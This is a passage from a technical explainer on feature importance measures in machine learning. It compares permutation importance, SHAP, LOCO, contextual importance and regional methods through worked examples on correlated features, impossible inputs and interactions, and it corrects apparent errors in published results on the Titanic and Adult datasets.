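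The earlier example of lasso and ridge models fitted to two identical columns is close to this situation. If both columns and the outcome equal z, with variance 1, and we ignore the slight shrinkage from the penalties, the columns have permutation importances of 2 and 0 in the lasso model and 0.5 each in the ridge model. Their marginal SHAP values are z and 0 in the lasso model and z/2 each in the ridge model.

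Every method must violate at least one of the properties. Marginal SHAP values are not consistent, because they can differ between two perfect models. Conditional SHAP values are consistent, because they are z/2 for both columns in both models, but they assign importance to the column that the lasso model does not use. LOCO violates triviality, because it is zero for every column.

Only marginal SHAP values have the dummy property, although Harel and colleagues present their result as a conflict with SHAP in general. A perfect model's prediction f(x) equals the outcome y, so its expected prediction given any set of features is also the expected outcome given those features. Conditional SHAP values are computed from these expectations, so they are the same for every perfect model.

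The theorem also assumes perfect prediction, and its proof needs exact duplicates. With a correlation of 0.8, f = X_1 is the only best model in the bank example, so the proof doesn't apply. But near-duplicates are common, such as the mean and the maximum of the same measurement. With limited data, a model that favors one column may predict almost as well as a model that favors the other, and their marginal scores can then differ widely.

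Harel and colleagues add an example to show that importance isn't causation even when no features are duplicates. In their example, smoking causes cancer and leads people to chew gum, and doctors also tell people with earaches to chew gum. A researcher knows who chews gum and who has earaches, but not who smokes. Gum chewing is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Earaches are unrelated to cancer, but among people who chew gum, those without an earache are more likely to be smokers.

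Suppose that smoking S and earache E are independent with variance 1, that gum chewing is G = S + E, and that cancer risk equals S. The best model of cancer risk from G and E is G − E, so earache has a coefficient of −1, as if it protected people from cancer. Its permutation importance is 2, its LOCO is 0.5 and its Shapley effect is 0.25. These scores show that earache improves the prediction when gum chewing is also known, but not that earache has no effect on cancer. Switching between marginal and conditional removal can't supply the missing information about smoking.

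### Impossible inputs

Shuffling a correlated feature can create impossible inputs, as CI does when it changes an applicant's age but not their work experience. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) mention people who graduated from high school before they were born in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. In the bank example, income and home value differ by more than 2 for fewer than 2 in 1,000 applicants before shuffling and about 160 in 1,000 after. Mase, Owen and Seiler argue in *Variable Importance Without Impossible Data* that users can't trust an explanation that relies on such inputs.

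*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* shows how this distorts scores. Hooker and Mentch trained models on data in which the outcome was x_1 plus noise and x_2 was closely correlated with x_1. In regions without data, a random forest's trees average the nearest training cases, and in some trees x_2 determines which cases those are. The forest therefore seems to depend on x_2 more than it should. The predictions of neural networks trained on the same data varied widely in the empty regions, and this arbitrary variation also raises the importance scores.

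The distortion can change which features an analyst keeps. In a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low when Hooker and Mentch shuffled it and refitted the forest. An analyst who relied on the first ranking might have kept temperature instead of the year, which ranked higher after refitting.

A correctly specified linear model doesn't have this problem. It applies the same coefficients to an impossible applicant as to a real one, and permutation importance is 2w_j² Var(X_j) whatever the correlations. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated a simulation by Hooker and Mentch in which two of ten features have a correlation of 0.9. With ordinary shuffling, the correlation raised these two features' scores in the random forest but changed them little in the linear model and the neural network.

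Interaction terms remove this protection. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted the Boston housing data with a regression that included products of every pair of features. It predicted held-out prices well, with an R² of about 0.92, but shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220, which is 2.6 times the variance of the prices. The SHAP values were also unreasonable. For one house with a predicted price of $6,000, the property tax rate had a SHAP value of $448,000. The calculation had used artificial versions of the house with predicted prices as low as minus $1 million.

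Conditional methods avoid most of these inputs by drawing feature j from values that are plausible given the other features. Fisher and colleagues proposed predicting the feature from the others and shuffling only the prediction errors, but the results can still fall outside the feature's possible range. Borgonovo and colleagues fix this with an additional transformation:

1. Replace each feature's values with normally distributed scores that have the same ranks.
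2. Predict the scores of feature j from those of the other features.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors across rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the new scores back to the feature's original units by rank.

The altered data provably have the same distribution as the original data if the transformed features are jointly normal. In the housing regression, the importance of zoning fell from about 220 to 0.72, and the property tax rate and access to highways became the most important features. Another conditional method, which generates artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, reduced the zoning score only to 54, so the score still depends on which conditional method is used. The random forest's scores changed much less than the regression's.

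Conditional methods remove errors, but they also change what the score measures. In a linear model with jointly normal features, conditional permutation importance is 2w_j² Var(X_j)(1 − R_j²), twice LOCO. For income in the bank example, it is 0.72, while the unrestricted score is 2, even though the model made no extrapolation error. Borgonovo and colleagues treat the conditional value as the "ground truth". In their simulation, that value falls from 0.167 to 0.033 for the two correlated features, although the features' coefficients don't change. The conditional score is right for an analyst who wants to know what information only that feature provides, and the unrestricted score is right for an engineer who wants to know how strongly the linear model responds to the feature.

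The engineer needs to know whether the model behaves sensibly on the shuffled data. Borgonovo and colleagues suggest plotting the predictions before and after shuffling. In the housing regression, ordinary shuffling of the zoning feature produced a long tail of extreme predictions, and restricted shuffling removed it. But the plot can miss the random forest's bias toward correlated features, because a forest's predictions are averages of training outcomes and always stay within the range of those outcomes.

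## Interactions: when local scores add up to a global one

A logistic regression has one list of coefficients, yet its CI scores vary between applicants when the output is a probability. If a model is additive, each feature has the same CI for every input, even if the model is nonlinear. Främling gives a stricter condition than necessary, attributing variation in CI to nonlinearity. On this account, a feature's CI depends on the input unless the model is linear, in which case it is constant and therefore also the feature's global importance.

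### One CI for every input

The proof is short. Write the additive model as

f(x) = w0 + Σ f_i(x_i)

and vary x_j while the rest of the input stays fixed. Only f_j changes. The other terms add up to some constant c, so the output runs from c + min f_j to c + max f_j, and

CI_j = (max f_j − min f_j) / (MAX − MIN)

The constant c, the only part that depended on the other features, cancels. If the features can take every combination of values, the whole output range is the sum of the separate ranges, so the CI scores add up to 1.

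We would expect this given the method's origin. In a weighted sum of utility functions, the weight k_j is the same for every option, whatever shape the functions have.

Främling's own nonlinear test function bears this out:

f = 0.7x_1 sin(10x_1) + 0.3x_2 sin(10x_2) + x_3² + (2x_4⁴ − 1.5x_4²)

It is wavy, but each term contains only one feature. The table compares the exact CI scores with Främling's estimates.

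| CI | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, at every input | 30.0% | 12.9% | 32.1% | 25.1% |
| Estimated average over 1,000 inputs | 29.8% | 11.7% | 33.3% | 25.2% |
| Estimated at one input | 30.0% | 12.8% | 32.1% | 25.1% |

The averages are slightly off, probably because Främling trained a set of decision trees to approximate the function, and the fit was close but not exact (R² = 0.992).

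However, a constant CI doesn't prove that a model is additive. A staircase light with a switch on each of two floors is a counterexample. Flipping either switch always turns the light on or off, so each switch has a CI of 1 whatever the position of the other. But the light's state can't be written as a sum of one function per switch. The only sign of this in the scores is that they add up to 2.

### Features that work only together

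The simplest model with an interaction is

f = x_1 x_2

with both features between 0 and 1. Varying x_1 moves the output from 0 to x_2, so the CI of x_1 is x_2, and the CI of x_2 is x_1. At the point (1, 1), both features have a CI of 1. At (0, 0), both have a CI of 0, although together they can move the output across its whole range.

For the person with neither a car nor a garage, this means that getting just one of them would not help. That is correct as advice about single changes, but a chart of all-zero CI scores could mislead readers into thinking that cars and garages don't matter. CU doesn't help either, since it is undefined for both features at this point.

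A model in which either feature is enough, f = x_1 + x_2 − x_1x_2, has the same problem when both features equal 1. An applicant with two sufficient reasons for approval would see a CI of 0 for both, because losing either one alone would not change the output.

CIU addresses interactions by scoring sets of features. Patil and Främling (2023) develop this approach in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, where they acknowledge that a weighted sum can't represent logical functions such as AND and OR. The method varies all the features in a set at once and divides the resulting output range by the whole output range, or by the output range of a larger set. In the product model, the set {x_1, x_2} has a CI of 1 at every input, including (0, 0).

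Patil and Främling tried this on a random forest that predicts who survived the Titanic. For an eight-year-old boy with a predicted survival chance of 63.6%, the number of siblings or spouses aboard had a CI of 0.256, the number of parents or children had 0.244, and the two together had 0.498. The ticket price had 0.166, the cabin class had 0.212, and the two together had 0.388. Patil and Främling stress that a group's CI is not the sum of its members' scores unless the model is linear, though again it is enough for the model to be additive. Here the sums, 0.500 and 0.378, are close to the group scores, so there is little sign of an interaction within either group.

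The estimates may also be too rough to detect a small interaction. Patil and Främling report that ticket price accounts for 0.66 of its group's range, which implies a CI of about 0.26 instead of 0.166.

Scoring sets of features solves the problem at (0, 0) only if someone chooses the right set. Twenty features form 190 pairs and many more sets of three or more, so Patil and Främling have an expert group features by meaning, such as family or wealth. But features in different groups may also interact. Age and gender might well interact on a ship whose crew gave women and children priority in the lifeboats, but this example puts each in a group of its own.

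### Main effects and interactions

Statisticians have a systematic way to find what belongs to a single feature and what belongs to a combination. Functional ANOVA (for "analysis of variance") splits any model into a constant, a main effect for each feature, an interaction for each pair, and so on up to the full set:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

The constant is the average prediction. The main effect of a feature is the expected prediction when we know only that feature, minus the constant. The interaction of a pair is the expected prediction when we know both features, minus the constant and the two main effects. Larger sets follow the same pattern.

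If x_1 and x_2 are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the product model splits into

x_1x_2 = 1/4 + (x_1/2 − 1/4) + (x_2/2 − 1/4) + (x_1 − 1/2)(x_2 − 1/2)

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) use this decomposition in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* to sort importance scores by how much of the interactions they include:

- A **pure effect** is what a feature adds when we learn it before all the others. It contains the main effect and no interactions.
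- A **full effect** is what the feature adds when we learn it after all the others. It contains the main effect and the whole of every interaction that involves the feature.
- A **partial effect** is the Shapley value. It contains the main effect and an equal share of each interaction, so half of a pair's interaction and a third of a triple's.

For x_1 in the product model, the three effects on a single prediction are as follows.

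| Effect of x_1 | At (0, 0) | At (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Partial (SHAP value) | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| Full | 0 | 0.5 |

CI uses the extremes of the output instead of averages, so it doesn't belong to this family. But it resembles a full effect, because the other features keep their actual values while one varies. So both are zero at (0, 0), where the SHAP value is nonzero.

The same classification covers global scores. Here the rows show what the score divides up.

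| | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictions | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
| Model performance | Performance with the feature alone | SAGE | Permutation importance |

In the product model, the interaction produces one seventh of the variance, so each feature has a first-order index of 43%, a Shapley effect of 50% and a total index of 57%. Permutation importance matches its table cell only up to a constant factor, because under squared error it is twice the full effect for a perfect model.

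If a model is additive and we use marginal removal, all interactions are zero, and the pure, partial and full effects on a prediction are identical. Conditional removal can create interactions even in a linear model. In the bank example, where the score is the applicant's income, home value gets a main effect of 0.8x_2, which an interaction of −0.8x_2 cancels.

The choice among pure, partial and full effects can change the sign of a feature's effect. Fumagalli and colleagues used a language model to rate the sentiment of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects. The word suggests a complaint on its own, but after "bad" it signals that something better follows.

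How a measure treats interactions can also affect whether a feature appears to matter. In a tree model of California house prices, median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices might have dropped median income from the model.

Comparing pure and full effects takes little computation, since each effect requires the value of only two sets of features, while an exact Shapley value requires the values of all 2^d sets. A large difference between the two effects proves that the feature takes part in interactions, but a small one doesn't rule them out, because two interactions can cancel on a single prediction.

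### Splitting the data until the scores agree

Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two scores remove features in the same way and measure the same quantity, whether a prediction, a variance or a loss, they can disagree only because of interactions. The difference between a feature's two scores is then exactly a weighted sum of the interactions that involve the feature.

The theorem concerns interactions in the value function v, which can exist even when the model has none. Suppose the triage score f = A + B equals each patient's true severity, and we remove a feature by averaging the prediction over it. If we measure performance by absolute error, A has a pure effect of 0.09 and a full effect of 0.20, because the absolute value in the loss creates an interaction between A and B. Under squared error, both effects are 0.99.

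Herbinger and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the model

f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4

where x_1 is normally distributed with mean 0, and x_2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The pure effect of x_1 is zero for everyone, because its effects at the two values of x_2 cancel. Its full effect is 3x_1x_2. But if we look only at cases with x_2 = 1, both effects are 3x_1, and among cases with x_2 = −1, both are −3x_1. Splitting the data on x_2 has removed the disagreement.

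Their method, GRANITE, searches for such splits automatically:

1. It computes the pure and full effects for a sample of cases by exchanging feature values between every pair of rows.
2. It tries splitting the sample on each feature, with up to 40 candidate thresholds, and recomputes the effects within each part.
3. It keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement.
4. It repeats the search within each part until the regions reach a minimum size or the tree reaches a maximum depth.
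5. It undoes splits that achieved too little.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals. The main split was between working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, and other days, when they peak in the afternoon. The working-day feature had no main effect on the variance of the predictions, so a pure score would have given it no importance. The table shows how much disagreement remained in new data as the tree of splits grew deeper. A depth of three allows up to eight regions.

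| Scores compared | Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure and full effects on predictions | Boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| | Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| | Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Pure effect on performance and permutation importance | Boosted trees | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| | Neural network | 36% | 12% | 3% |
| | Random forest | 41% | 15% | 4% |

The method chooses splits to reduce disagreement, so a drop is expected. The useful finding is that so few regions were enough, and that the result was similar for three kinds of model. Feature importance also differed between regions. In the early morning, no feature mattered much. Later in the day, the year mattered more than temperature on working days but less on other days.

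This method suits the rental data because the working-day feature has only two values. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smoothly changing effects may need many regions. In the product model x_1x_2, splitting one feature's range in half reduces the average squared disagreement to a quarter, and splitting the other's as well reduces it to a sixteenth, but no finite number of splits removes it. One can also split only to remove interactions among three or more features and leave pairwise interactions in place. For the rentals, a single split on working days then left an interaction between hour and temperature that a reader can inspect in a plot.

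Regional scores can hide the importance of the feature that defines the regions. Among cases with x_2 = 1, x_2 doesn't vary, so its regional importance is zero, and x_1 gets all the credit for the term 3x_1x_2. The importance of x_2 shows only in how the analyst divided the data, so someone who reads the rankings without the definitions of the regions would conclude that x_2 is irrelevant.

For independent features, Herbinger and colleagues also connect the disagreement on single predictions with the disagreement between global scores. For each feature, the squared difference between its full and pure effects on a prediction is averaged over the data. The sum of these averages over all features equals the sum of the differences between the features' full and pure contributions to the variance. In the example, the squared difference for x_1 averages 9, which is also the variance that x_1 contributes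 only through its interaction.

### Which local scores average to a global one

Harel and colleagues turn the natural idea that a global score should be the average of the local ones into two requirements. The global value of every set of features must be the average of its local values, and the global importance of every feature must be the average of its local importances. They prove that one published score can't meet both.

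The score is marginal contribution importance (MCI), the largest increase in value that a feature brings to any set of other features. It suits biologists who don't want to miss a relevant gene, because two identical columns both get full credit instead of sharing it. The proof needs only two features, P and Q, and two cases:

| Value of the set | Case 1 | Case 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
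| P | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P and Q | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

In case 1, P adds nothing alone but adds 1 once we have Q, so its MCI is 1. In case 2, it adds 1 alone and nothing after Q, so its MCI is again 1. The average is 1. But in the column of averages, P adds 0.5 either way, so its global MCI is only 0.5. For Q, the local scores of 2 and 1 average 1.5, while the global score is 1. (The published proof contains arithmetic slips, but they don't affect the conclusion.)

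The conflict arises because P is most useful alongside different sets of other features in the two cases. The local MCI scores use the best set for each case, while the global score uses one set for both. The average of the local scores can therefore be higher than the global score, but never lower.

Shapley values come out the same whether we average before or after calculating them, because they are weighted sums of the values v(S) and the weights don't depend on the case. In the example, P has Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5, and Q has 1.5 and 0.5. Their averages, 1 and 0.5, are the Shapley values of the last column. Pure and full effects also pass the test, for the same reason.

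This is why the credits for single deliveries averaged exactly to the courier firm's SAGE values. As Covert and colleagues show, the game that defines SAGE is the average of the games for single cases, so the average of their Shapley values must equal the SAGE values. The result holds for any model and any loss, even if features interact or are correlated. In practice, estimating SAGE directly takes less computation than explaining every case first.

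The popular global version of SHAP isn't covered, because taking absolute values before averaging is not a weighted sum. Squaring before averaging isn't either. In an additive model with independent features, a feature's mean squared SHAP value is its contribution to the variance of the predictions, but this can fail when features interact. In the model with 3x_1x_2, x_1 and x_2 each have a SHAP value of 1.5x_1x_2, whose mean square is 2.25. The two mean squares add up to 4.5, half of the term's variance of 9. Shapley effects, which divide the variance itself, give each feature 4.5.

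Främling's global CI is defined as the average of the local scores, so it can't be inconsistent with them. In an additive model, this average depends only on ranges, but interactions make it depend on the distribution of the data as well. In the product model, for example, the average CI of x_1 is the mean of x_2. If x_2 is usually close to 0.1, the global CI of x_1 is about 0.1, however widely x_1 varies.

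### Credit for a feature the prediction doesn't use

Local SHAP values add up correctly, but with interactions they can include credit from parts of the model that have nothing to do with the case at hand. *Regional Explanations* demonstrates this with a model made of two linear pieces:

f = x_1 + x_2 if x_6 ≤ 0
f = x_3 + x_4 if x_6 > 0

All the features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A lender, for example, might use one formula for existing customers and another for new ones. Changing x_3 has no effect on an existing customer's score, but x_3 still gets a SHAP value of a quarter of x_3. SHAP averages over every order in which the features can be revealed, and in half of them we learn x_3 before we know which formula applies. In those orders x_3 contributes half its value, because there is a 50% chance that it matters, and in the rest it contributes nothing. The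 SHAP value of x_1, which the formula does use, is three quarters of x_1.

An existing customer with x_1 = 0.2, x_3 = 0.8, and zero for x_2 and x_4 has a score of 0.2. The average score is 0.

| Effect on the prediction | x_1 (used) | x_3 (not used) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Partial (SHAP value) | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Full | 0.2 | 0 |

The unused feature, x_3, ranks first by SHAP value. *Regional Explanations* considers this to violate a basic principle, since x_3 neither influences the output here nor is correlated with anything that does. The paper proves a general formula for models that are linear within each of several box-shaped regions. It also applies its conclusion to neural networks with piecewise-linear activations, although their regions usually aren't boxes.

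SHAP compares this customer with an average over a baseline that includes new customers, so the comparison has to involve the formula for new customers. This doesn't help a customer who reads the explanation to find out which entries their own score depends on. A full effect or CI answers that question correctly by giving x_3 a value of zero.

*Regional Explanations* addresses this problem with R-LOCO, a version of LOCO for groups of similar cases. For each case, the method calculates how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. A standard clustering algorithm then groups cases with similar scores, and each case gets its group's average score for each feature. A new case joins the group whose members are closest to it in the original features.

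In the example with two formulas, if a group lies entirely within one region, the scores of x_1 to x_4 depend only on that region's formula. *Regional Explanations* states this for every feature, but it isn't true of x_6. Without x_6, a model fitted to the whole dataset has no information about which formula applies, so its best prediction is the average of the two. The score of x_6 then depends on both formulas. If the groups are exactly the two regions, x_6 scores the same as each of the two features that the region's formula uses, so R-LOCO, unlike GRANITE, still gives importance to the feature that separates the regions. R-LOCO also needs only a record of the model's predictions.

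*Regional Explanations* tested R-LOCO on the two-formula model and two more complicated ones. It scored each method by the share of its top-ranked features that the case's own formula uses, excluding the features that define the regions.

| Method | Two linear formulas | Curved formulas | Formulas with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
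| LOCO (global) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

The advantage of R-LOCO over global LOCO is easy to believe, since a single ranking can't be right for both formulas. The 41% reported for SHAP in the first column is harder to accept, as it is roughly what random guessing among five features would achieve. Exact SHAP values would be three quarters of each used feature and one quarter of each unused one, so about 80% of the top two features would be ones the formula uses. SHAP gives some credit to unused features, but not nearly enough to explain the reported result, so some of the gap probably comes from how the experiment estimated or scored the values.

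R-LOCO can also fail completely. If f is x_2 for positive x_1 and −x_2 for negative x_1, dropping either feature raises the squared error by x_2² in both regions. The lists are therefore identical, so no clustering algorithm can separate the regions. *Regional Explanations* suggests adding the signed change in the prediction to each list, which distinguishes the regions.

R-LOCO was compared with other methods on two real datasets, about diabetes and Californian housing, by setting each method's highest-ranked features to zero and measuring how far a tree model's performance fell. R-LOCO caused the largest drop on the diabetes data. On the housing data it was best for the top three features, and an earlier regional method was slightly better after that. The test measures lost performance, as R-LOCO does but SHAP does not, so the results show that R-LOCO finds features that matter for accuracy,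 not that its explanations are better in general.

### Checking whether a model is nearly additive

Real models are rarely additive, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for when one is close enough. Its example is a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease and sees a plot in which the SHAP value for age rises with age. In one case, the model would predict a lower risk if the patient were older, though the doctor will probably conclude the opposite from the plot. As age increases and everything else stays the same, the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can fall by more than the value for age rises.

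The plot can be trusted if each feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature. With marginal removal, this happens exactly when the model is additive. Günther and colleagues prove an approximate version for any region of the data. If the SHAP value of each of the d features has an average variance of at most ε among cases with the same value of that feature, then some additive model matches f in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε.

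The proof constructs the additive model by setting its function for feature j to the average SHAP value of j among cases with the same x_j. Since the SHAP values add up to the prediction, the additive model's error is the sum of the d SHAP values' deviations from these averages. Each deviation has a mean square of at most ε, so the mean square of their sum is at most d²ε. It reaches that limit when the deviations are all equal and each has a mean square of ε.

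The product model x_1x_2 reaches the bound. Each SHAP value deviates from its average by half the interaction, so ε is 1/576, and with two features the bound is 4/576 = 1/144. This equals the variance of the interaction, which the additive model misses. With more features the bound can be loose. For ten features whose SHAP values each deviate from their average with a standard deviation of 0.01, it allows a typical error of up to 0.1.

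Günther and colleagues propose that whoever supplies an explanation should attach a card with this kind of information. The doctor's card shows the SHAP values for age among the 50 most similar patients, along with the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age varies for any of them. The doctor can read the plot as the effect of age if those two changes are close together, but the card carries a warning against doing so if they are far apart.

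Enouen and Liu suggest a simpler check for a whole dataset by training an additive model and comparing its accuracy with that of the original. They prove that SHAP can reliably confirm or reject hypotheses about a model only if the model has no interactions, so a large gap in accuracy is a reason to distrust SHAP values. They report that models with only main effects and pairwise interactions often match the best results on tabular data but fall far short of them on images.

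Interactions can matter for a particular case even when an additive approximation fits well on average. The best additive approximation to x_1x_2 explains 86% of its variance, which many analysts would accept. But at (0, 0) it predicts −0.25 instead of 0, an error of a quarter of the output range. At this same point, both CI scores are zero while both SHAP values are nonzero.

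## How far the scores agree on real models and real decision-makers

In a trained model, differences in spread, correlated features and interactions all occur together, so we can't predict from the formulas how far the scores will disagree. Främling measured the disagreement in the 2023 paper. Permutation importance, mean CI and the mean absolute SHAP value all agreed in the linear test. Främling then compared them on a curved function with a known formula, a model of survival on the Titanic and a model of income.

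### A curved function

Främling trained boosted decision trees on the wavy additive function from the previous section, using the same grid of inputs as in the linear test, and averaged each score over 50 runs. Permutation importance was again based on absolute error. The features ranked in the same order on all three scores, but their shares differed.

We can predict most of the difference. The formulas for linear models carry over to additive ones if we replace w_j x_j with the feature's own function, f_j(x_j). Permutation importance is then the mean gap between two random values of f_j, and the mean absolute SHAP value is the mean absolute deviation of f_j. Calculating both on Främling's grid gives these shares:

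| Score | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, predicted | 30.7% | 13.2% | 36.1% | 20.1% |
| Permutation, measured | 30.5% | 13.0% | 36.4% | 20.1% |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, predicted | 29.4% | 12.6% | 38.3% | 19.8% |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, measured | 29.4% | 11.6% | 39.5% | 19.6% |
| Mean CI, measured | 29.8% | 11.7% | 33.3% | 25.2% |

The predictions are never off by more than 1.2 percentage points, so the scores disagree here almost entirely because they measure spread differently, rather than because of sampling or errors in the trees. The clearest case is x_4, whose term, 2x_4⁴ − 1.5x_4², stays between −0.28 and 0 until x_4 reaches about 0.87, then climbs to 0.5. CI includes the whole climb, while the other two scores give it little weight because few inputs have an x_4 that high.

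Främling concludes that nobody can say which score is most correct, because each uses a slightly different definition. That seems right. CI took 618 seconds to compute, compared with 1,861 for permutation importance and 35,501 for SHAP.

### Survival on the Titanic

The Titanic data cover 2,179 people. Främling's random forest correctly predicted survival for 81.1% of the people in a held-out quarter of the data. Permutation importance used the share of wrong classifications as its loss, and the other two scores used 500 randomly chosen people in each of 50 runs.

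| Feature | Permutation | Mean CI | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.244 | 0.236 | 0.479 |
| Class | 0.163 | 0.254 | 0.185 |
| Age | 0.157 | 0.227 | 0.142 |
| Fare | 0.152 | 0.156 | 0.107 |
| Port of embarkation | 0.098 | 0.059 | 0.038 |
| Siblings or spouses aboard | 0.096 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| Parents or children aboard | 0.089 | 0.029 | 0.017 |

In the table, CI ranks class above gender, although Främling writes that all the methods agree on the order. The difference of 0.018 is several times the reported variation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It may arise because gender has two values and class has more. CI compares the best value with the worst, and a feature with more values has more chances to include an extreme one.

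The CI scores in the table have almost certainly been divided by their total too, although Främling describes doing this only for the permutation and SHAP scores, as CI already has a fixed scale. The CI scores in the table add up to 1.00. Raw CI scores need not add up to 1 in a model with interactions, and for one passenger whose scores Främling lists separately, they add up to 1.97. It would therefore be a mistake to read gender's 0.236 as the part of the probability scale that gender can cover for a typical passenger.

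That passenger is the eight-year-old boy from the previous section, whose predicted survival chance was 63.6%. Främling thinks SHAP overemphasizes his age, which gets a value of 0.749. But the boy's seven SHAP values add up to 0.754, and by local accuracy they should add up to his predicted chance minus the average prediction, a difference that can't exceed 0.636. There is an error in the calculation or the table, so the 0.749 isn't evidence against SHAP.

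### Income, and why race scores 7.6%

Främling's last model and one of Okeson and colleagues' models both used the Adult census data. The data describe 30,162 people, and Främling's boosted trees predicted the income class correctly for 86.2% of the test set. The first, third and fourth columns of numbers below are Främling's, and the second is a correction we derive next.

| Feature | Permutation | Permutation above the floor | Mean CI | Mean absolute SHAP value |
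|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 10.0% | 28% | 10.4% | 22.7% |
| Capital gain | 9.9% | 27% | 29.9% | 14.0% |
| Education | 8.9% | 15% | 12.0% | 17.8% |
| Age | 8.5% | 10% | 7.8% | 12.2% |
| Occupation | 8.3% | 8% | 7.3% | 12.8% |
| Capital loss | 8.2% | 7% | 17.2% | 5.0% |
| Hours per week | 7.8% | 2% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| Relationship | 7.7% | 1% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Type of employer | 7.7% | 1% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
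| Sex | 7.6% | 0% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Native country | 7.6% | 0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Race | 7.6% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The permutation scores look strange because they are almost equal, and race gets 7.6% although its CI and SHAP scores are both zero. If a person's race never affects the prediction, shuffling race can't raise the model's error.

Främling's software probably divided the two errors instead of subtracting them. Främling reports using the R package iml for the SHAP values, and used default settings throughout. The permutation scores are labeled "CE", which matches iml's name for classification error. According to RDocumentation, an online collection of R manuals, iml's permutation function reports a ratio, like Fisher and colleagues' model reliance, unless the user asks for a difference. The manual for an older version, RDocumentation's *FeatureImp*, doesn't list that option, but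 it also defines importance as the factor by which the error increases.

When a feature's importance is the ratio of the model's error after shuffling that feature to its error before, a useless feature scores 1. If an analyst divides twelve such scores by their total, even a useless feature gets a positive share, and no useful feature gets a smaller one. If race has a ratio of 1 and a share of 7.6%, the twelve ratios add up to about 13.2. Of that total, 12 comes from the baseline of 1 per feature, and only about 1.2 reflects lost accuracy. Marital status, with a share of 10.0%, would then have a ratio of 10.0/7.6 = 1.32, so shuffling it raises the error by about a third.

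To recover the shares that a difference would have given, we subtract 7.6 from every score and divide by the new total. Rounding in the published figures makes these shares uncertain by a point or two, but they still differ greatly from the published scores. Marital status and capital gain together now have more than half the importance, and five features have almost none.

Främling finds the high SHAP score for marital status, 23%, "difficult to explain", but it is no longer puzzling after the correction, because permutation importance then gives the feature even more, 28%. Only CI does not give it a high score.

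In the Titanic data, no feature scores zero under the other methods, so we can't tell exactly where the floor is. It can't be above 0.089, the lowest share in the column, unless shuffling that feature improved the predictions. Subtracting 0.089 from every score would raise gender's share from 24% to 41%. The true share is between those two figures, so SHAP's 48% share for gender is less surprising than Främling suggests.

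On the Titanic data, gender's score is 2.7 times the lowest one, so shuffling gender must have made the error at least 2.7 times as large. If the forest started with its test error of 18.9%, it would then have been wrong about 52% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Främling probably computed these scores on the forest's training rows, where its error is lower and where, as Ewald and colleagues warn, noise can look important.

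The floor hardly affects the tests on known functions. The model's error in those tests was close to zero before shuffling, so dividing the error after shuffling by it gives nearly the same shares as subtracting it.

### Rare capital gains

After the correction, the CI and permutation importance scores for capital gain are nearly the same, at 30% and 27%, although the published table seems to show a CI score three times as high as the permutation score. The SHAP score still differs from both, at 14%.

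Rare, large values could explain this gap, as they do for the emergency in the triage score. Only about 8% of people in the Adult data report any capital gain, and about 5% report a capital loss. Suppose a feature is nonzero for a share p of people and changes the model's output for them by a fixed amount. Its mean absolute SHAP value is then 2p(1 − p) times its range. That is 15% of the range for p = 8%, 10% for p = 5%, and 50% for a feature that splits people evenly.

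About half the people are married. If rarity alone explained the gap, the SHAP share divided by the CI share should be about 0.3 times as large for capital gain as for marital status, and about 0.2 times as large for capital loss. The table gives 0.21 and 0.13, so rarity accounts for most of the gap. The rest may be due to small nonzero gains and losses, which change the prediction little.

Capital gain has high permutation importance, although it is rare, because the loss is classification error. A large gain can push a prediction across the 50% threshold by itself, and most shuffles that add or remove a large gain cause a mistake. The same thing happened when the hospital only needed to flag patients with a severity above 8.

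Främling's text and tables also conflict on one person's case. According to the text, this person's capital gain is close to the best possible and is the most important feature for the prediction. In the table of the person's scores, however, capital gain has a CI of 0.241 and a CU of only 0.218, and marital status has the highest CI, 0.520.

### High rank correlations

Researchers often compare two importance scores with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores put the features in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the Adult data, it is about 0.94 between permutation importance and SHAP, 0.87 between permutation importance and CI, and 0.80 between CI and SHAP. Subtracting the floor doesn't affect these figures, because subtracting a constant from every score leaves their order unchanged.

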